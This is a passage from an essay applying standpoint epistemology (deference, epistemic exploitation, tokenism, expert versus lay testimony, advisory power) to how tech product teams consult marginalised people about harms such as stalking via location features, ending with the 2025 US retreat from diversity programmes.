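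### Deferring instead of learning

In *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, Tilton and Toole object to deference even when a company has found the right person to defer to. People reasonably defer to climate scientists because they lack the time to do the research themselves, although they could in principle. A general rule of deferring to marginalised people would need a stronger basis, which is that others can never reach the truth about oppression. Tilton and Toole reject this claim, known as the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis. They think standpoint theory calls for including people in an inquiry, and that deference ends the inquiry too early.

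They use a case from Pearlman and Williams to illustrate the practical problem. A café has put a mermaid or an alien on the door of its all-gender bathroom. A non-binary customer tells the owner that such signs are harmful, but doesn't explain why. An owner who simply defers will take the sign down, but won't be able to tell her staff what was wrong with it and may make a similar mistake on the menu. Similarly, a team that removes its location feature only because a refuge worker objected might well add a "friends nearby" badge the following year.

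Tilton and Toole recommend giving marginalised people's testimony *special weight* on subjects where their experience is relevant. Listeners who hear a surprising claim should ask why the speaker believes it, though the speaker may turn out to be wrong. If a claim conflicts with views popular among progressives, a team should not dismiss it as false consciousness before hearing the speaker's reasons.

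Pearlman and Williams defend deference as a duty that other considerations can override. It applies when the speaker knows more about the matter than the listener, who has no good reason to doubt the claim and ought to trust the speaker on it. The customer may have no time to explain the sign, and being asked for reasons can itself be a burden. The owner may read more about it afterwards, as long as she isn't looking for ways to discredit the customer. Pearlman and Williams limit their argument to speakers who have relevant facts the listener lacks, so it doesn't rest entirely on truths that outsiders can never learn. But they do think outsiders can't fully share the experience, and Tilton and Toole's criticism applies to that claim.

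How much a team can learn for itself also depends on how long the learning takes. Brancazio and Levy think that an outsider needs years of immersion to see the world as members of a group do. If so, a team launching in the spring will have to rely on others for part of what it needs to know. Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, combines the two approaches, asking philosophers both to defer to marginalised people and to hold continuing discussions with them, starting from trust.

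The most useful idea here for a company is Pearlman and Williams's distinction between *epistemic deference* (believing what someone says because one trusts them) and *actional deference* (acting on what they say). They imagine a game in which one player must defuse a bomb while teammates read out a manual. With two seconds left, the teammates, who have often been wrong, say to press the red button. The player should press it but need not believe them.

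A product team is often in a similar position. In an invented example, the team thinks there is only a 5% chance that the tester is right about stalkers. If she is right, launching with the feature on would do harm that the team values at 100. Leaving it off for a month to investigate would mean a loss of 2. The expected harm of launching now is 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is more than 2, so the team should wait even though it thinks she is probably wrong. With these values, waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance that she is right exceeds 2%. The weak point is the estimate of harm, because a team that dreads a delay has an incentive to set it low.

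### What it costs to be the teacher

In *Epistemic Exploitation*, Berenstain (2016) defines the term as privileged people compelling marginalised people to educate them about the oppression they face. In one example, a white stranger touches the hair of Amina, a Black woman, and Amina tells her not to. Amina's white companion, Ben, asks why she was so rude. Amina is tired and doesn't want to explain, but if she refuses, he may think of her as an angry Black woman. Berenstain calls this a *double bind* because either choice would leave her worse off.

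Explaining may lead to more work for Amina. If Ben misunderstands her and objects, bystanders may think his objection is a good one unless she answers it. Berenstain also thinks that this is a rather ineffective way to teach privileged listeners, because they are less likely to believe an account of oppression from someone who has experienced it. Even a successful lesson takes time that Amina could have spent on something else.

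Companies can exploit people in this way without anyone being rude, as when the colleagues of an engineer in Widder's interviews left the ethics paperwork to her. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi, 2026) defines epistemic exploitation as work beyond a fair share of the total. A company could partly measure this. If a team of eight has 16 hours of such work a month, a fair share is two hours each, and someone who does 12 has an excess of ten. But hours don't show whether that person could have refused, or how it feels to tell seven colleagues about being stalked.

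If companies responded to Berenstain by never asking anyone, they would learn less. In *Epistemic Entrapment*, Neal (2018) agrees that Berenstain has identified ways of inquiring that people should avoid, but objects that the account creates new barriers. Neal argues for a right of exit instead. Berenstain does allow that marginalised people may freely choose to teach. A team can also save them work by first reading what refuges have published and asking only about what it can't find there.

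Davis (2016), in *Typecasts, Tokens, and Spokespersons*, adds that people can wrong a speaker by giving her too much credibility. Davis describes a man who asks another shopper where to find dryer sheets. She tells him she doesn't work there, and he replies that he knows, "but you're a woman!" He credits her with knowledge because of a stereotype, and he could have asked any other woman for the same reason.

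Davis thinks an institution does much the same when it includes someone only to speak for her group. One Latina professor found that her university called on her whenever it needed someone to talk about Latino people but otherwise ignored her research. A woman on a product team may likewise find that her colleagues ask her how women see the location feature but don't ask for her opinion on the database.

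Low numbers make this more likely. If managers drew teams of eight at random from Nvidia's technical staff, nearly half of the teams with any women would have only one. If they drew from its US staff, about 93% of the teams with any Black members would have only one. Davis recommends changing the setting as well as the listeners' attitudes, and hiring more than one person from a group would be one way to change the setting.

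Companies usually try to meet these objections with pay, a right to refuse, or more participants.

| Measure | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | The company no longer gets the work for nothing | The person may need the money too much to refuse or to criticise the company |
| A right to refuse | Nobody has to relive a bad experience for a colleague's benefit | The project may go ahead anyway, so refusing can mean having no say in it |
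| Several participants | No one person has to speak for a whole group | They may all come from the same narrow circle |

Davis warns that people who agree to do work can still be exploited if they agree from a weak bargaining position. One African American assistant professor wanted to turn down a forum on reparations, a topic outside their expertise, but found it impossible to refuse a senior colleague who had once headed the department. A company could have someone other than an employee's manager make such requests, and not tell the manager who refused.

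Even that would not help much when the company has already decided to build the product. Radi, writing for Philosophie InDebate, uses the term *epistemic extortion* for cases where institutions ask trans groups, among others, to help with projects that will affect them and will go ahead regardless. If the messaging company will launch the feature anyway, a refuge worker may give up her afternoon just to make it a little less dangerous. Paying her is still better than not paying her, but it doesn't remove the pressure on her to take part.

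### When testimony and expertise conflict

People sometimes misunderstand what is happening to them, and a specialist may understand it better. Brancazio and Levy think this creates a dilemma for a listener who takes Fricker seriously. Discounting the speaker's account may be a testimonial injustice, but if she lacks the concepts to describe her experience, accepting her account as it stands may leave her without help.

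The best examples come from medicine. Adults diagnosed with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) often report that their lives finally make sense, though some at first thought the diagnosis didn't apply to them. ADHD is a pattern of attention and behaviour over years, which other people may notice more easily than the person who has it. Similarly, someone having a first panic attack may insist that it is a heart attack, because the symptoms are alike.

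Doctors also make the opposite mistake. Brancazio and Levy cite a woman with stomach pain at night whose doctors gave her anxiety medication that did not relieve the pain. The two think experts should be far more cautious about overruling patients. Specialists' knowledge has gaps too, often because of who chooses the research. In Britain, researchers have produced more than five times as many studies of erectile dysfunction as of premenstrual syndrome.

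In the stalking case, a user may tell the company that her partner likes to know where she is and that she finds the feature convenient. A refuge worker who hears the rest of her story may conclude that her partner is coercively controlling her. The worker could be right, but she could also be mistaking an ordinary marriage for an abusive one because she sees so much abuse at work.

The team can rely on different people for different parts of this. The user is the best source on what her partner does and how she feels about it, the refuge worker on what such behaviour tends to lead to, and an engineer on what the app reveals. If the refuge worker thinks controlling partners notice when the feature is turned off, the team can also check whether the app makes this visible and whether other refuges have seen the same thing.

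Brancazio and Levy think an expert is most likely to be able to correct someone when the two share a social position but the expert has had opportunities the other person has not, as in the women's groups of the 1970s. A former refuge resident who now works there would be a good person to talk to the user. The user may also find it easier to disagree with her than with a psychologist hired by the company.

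The team should require more evidence to let a specialist dismiss a report of harm than to let one add a danger to the list. A woman may come to harm if the specialist wrongly dismisses a report, whereas wrongly adding a danger usually wastes a few days of the team's time. However, this doesn't justify removing a feature whenever an expert is worried about the people who rely on it.

### When members of a group disagree

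Suppose two women who have each been stalked review the location feature. One wants the company to scrap it, while the other uses it to share her location with her sister every evening and feels safer as a result. A team that has promised to defer to women who have been stalked can't defer to both.

Pearlman and Williams say that when equally well-placed speakers contradict each other, the listener no longer has a duty to defer to any of them, and may need to suspend judgement or investigate further. A team with a launch date will be tempted to "defer" to whoever already agrees with it, which Pearlman and Williams rule out. They also advise the listener to stop short of believing a lone dissenter in a group, or even to accept the majority's view.

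That advice works less well for finding rare dangers, which most of a group may not know about. Tilton and Toole's approach works better here because the team asks the dissenting member why she disagrees.

Asking for reasons may also resolve the disagreement. One woman is afraid of people who are in her contacts for practical reasons, and the other wants to share her location with one person she has chosen. If the feature were off by default and users turned it on for one contact at a time, both might be satisfied. Some disagreements will remain, such as how much inconvenience to millions of users is acceptable to protect a few thousand. Having been stalked is not enough to answer that question. Somebody at the company has to decide, and should give reasons that the losing side can examine.

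### Advice without authority

All of this assumes the company wants to know about the harm and would act on it. xAI's managers received repeated warnings about sexualised images, and more consultants would probably only have added to them. Consultation alone does not address the fourth point of failure, in which a team knows about a harm and goes ahead anyway.

In *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities*, Smith, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found little sharing of power in research either. They reviewed 91 empirical papers on generative AI and Black communities, of which only 14 involved members of those communities. In all 14, people gave advice or information to a project that someone else controlled, which Smith and colleagues call "participatory in method but not in authority". Researchers asked Black people what they needed from such systems in only four of the 91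 papers.

These research papers show what academics and industry researchers publish, but a company's product teams may do better or worse. Most of the papers tested existing models or built datasets, and such projects may have involved few decisions to share. Smith and colleagues write that no paper recommended regulation, but their table lists five that did. Either way, the contrast with public debate is large, since 13 of the 28 news articles, opinion pieces and reports they examined called for regulation.

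Smith and colleagues cite Mona Sloane and others, who argued in 2022 that participation is not a "design fix" for machine learning. Sloane and colleagues pointed out that an organisation can use the word "participation" for unpaid work for a system, advice on it, or shared power over it through a lasting relationship. They warned of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a project look fairer than it is.

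Advice is enough to fix some problems. In one of the 91 papers, researchers tested how chatbots give financial advice to speakers of African American English, and wrote test sentences that Smith and colleagues consider exaggerated stereotypes of the dialect. A fluent speaker could have corrected the sentences in a few minutes, and the researchers would have had no reason to reject the corrections.

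When acting on the adviser's warning would cost the company money, she needs some power. A veto is the obvious form, but a company could start with less. It could promise a written answer to every warning, which would at least create a record of why it went ahead. It could let advisers publish their objections, so that the public would not have to rely on leaks, as it did with the warning about OpenAI's "adult mode". Or it could let advisers delay a launch for 30 days, which would allow time to investigate a danger without ending the product.

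There are fair objections to giving outsiders the power to stop a launch. They don't bear the consequences of a delay, they may be wrong, and users who want the feature did not choose them. The power also increases the risk of elite capture, because it makes the adviser's seat more valuable to whoever holds it. A refuge that depends on the company's money might hesitate to use that power. A company could reduce this risk by letting several refuges choose the adviser and by fixing her pay in advance for several years.

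### After the retreat from diversity programmes

Since 2025, several large US technology companies have cut back their efforts to hire from underrepresented groups. In January of that year, Meta told staff it would close its main diversity programmes and stop requiring managers to consider candidates from a range of backgrounds for each opening. Google dropped its hiring targets the following month.

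Both companies gave legal reasons. Meta cited recent Supreme Court decisions, and Google cited court rulings and its obligations as a federal contractor. US law has long prohibited employers from choosing staff by race or sex. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions. The ruling did not directly change the law for employers, but it made similar challenges to them seem more likely to succeed. An executive order of January 2025 required federal contractors to certify that they run no unlawful diversity programmes, and a false certification could bring large penalties. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously held that members of majority groups need no extra evidence to bring a discrimination claim.

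Another reason Meta gave was that the term "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) had become charged, partly because some people understood it to mean preferential treatment. Andrea Lucas of the EEOC objects to workforce counts on similar grounds. An applicant rejected because of race has a genuine complaint, even if the company meant to improve its products. Critics suspect that some companies mainly wanted to please the new administration, and a company can have both legal and political motives.

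The retreat affects some forms of the remedy more than others. Hiring a woman because the team needs a woman was already legally risky in the US, and companies now have more reason to fear a lawsuit. Hiring someone because she has run a helpline for stalking victims is much safer, and also the better way to find the danger. The law is less clear about paid panels that recruit by race. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked an investment fund from reserving grants for businesses owned by Black women, under an 1866 law against racial discrimination in contracts. A company that fixed the number of paid raters from each ethnic group might face a similar challenge.

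Choosing people for their experience can't do everything that broader recruitment did. It works only once somebody has realised which experience matters, whereas a more varied team might point out a danger nobody had thought to look for. If companies also close the staff groups where disabled employees or women compare experiences, they will lose one of the places where, according to Engelstad, people come to see that a personal problem is shared.

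When a company stops publishing its figures, outsiders can't check whether its teams are becoming less varied, let alone whether they then miss more harms. The company may still recruit widely, though, and regular reporting doesn't guarantee that a company listens to its advisers.
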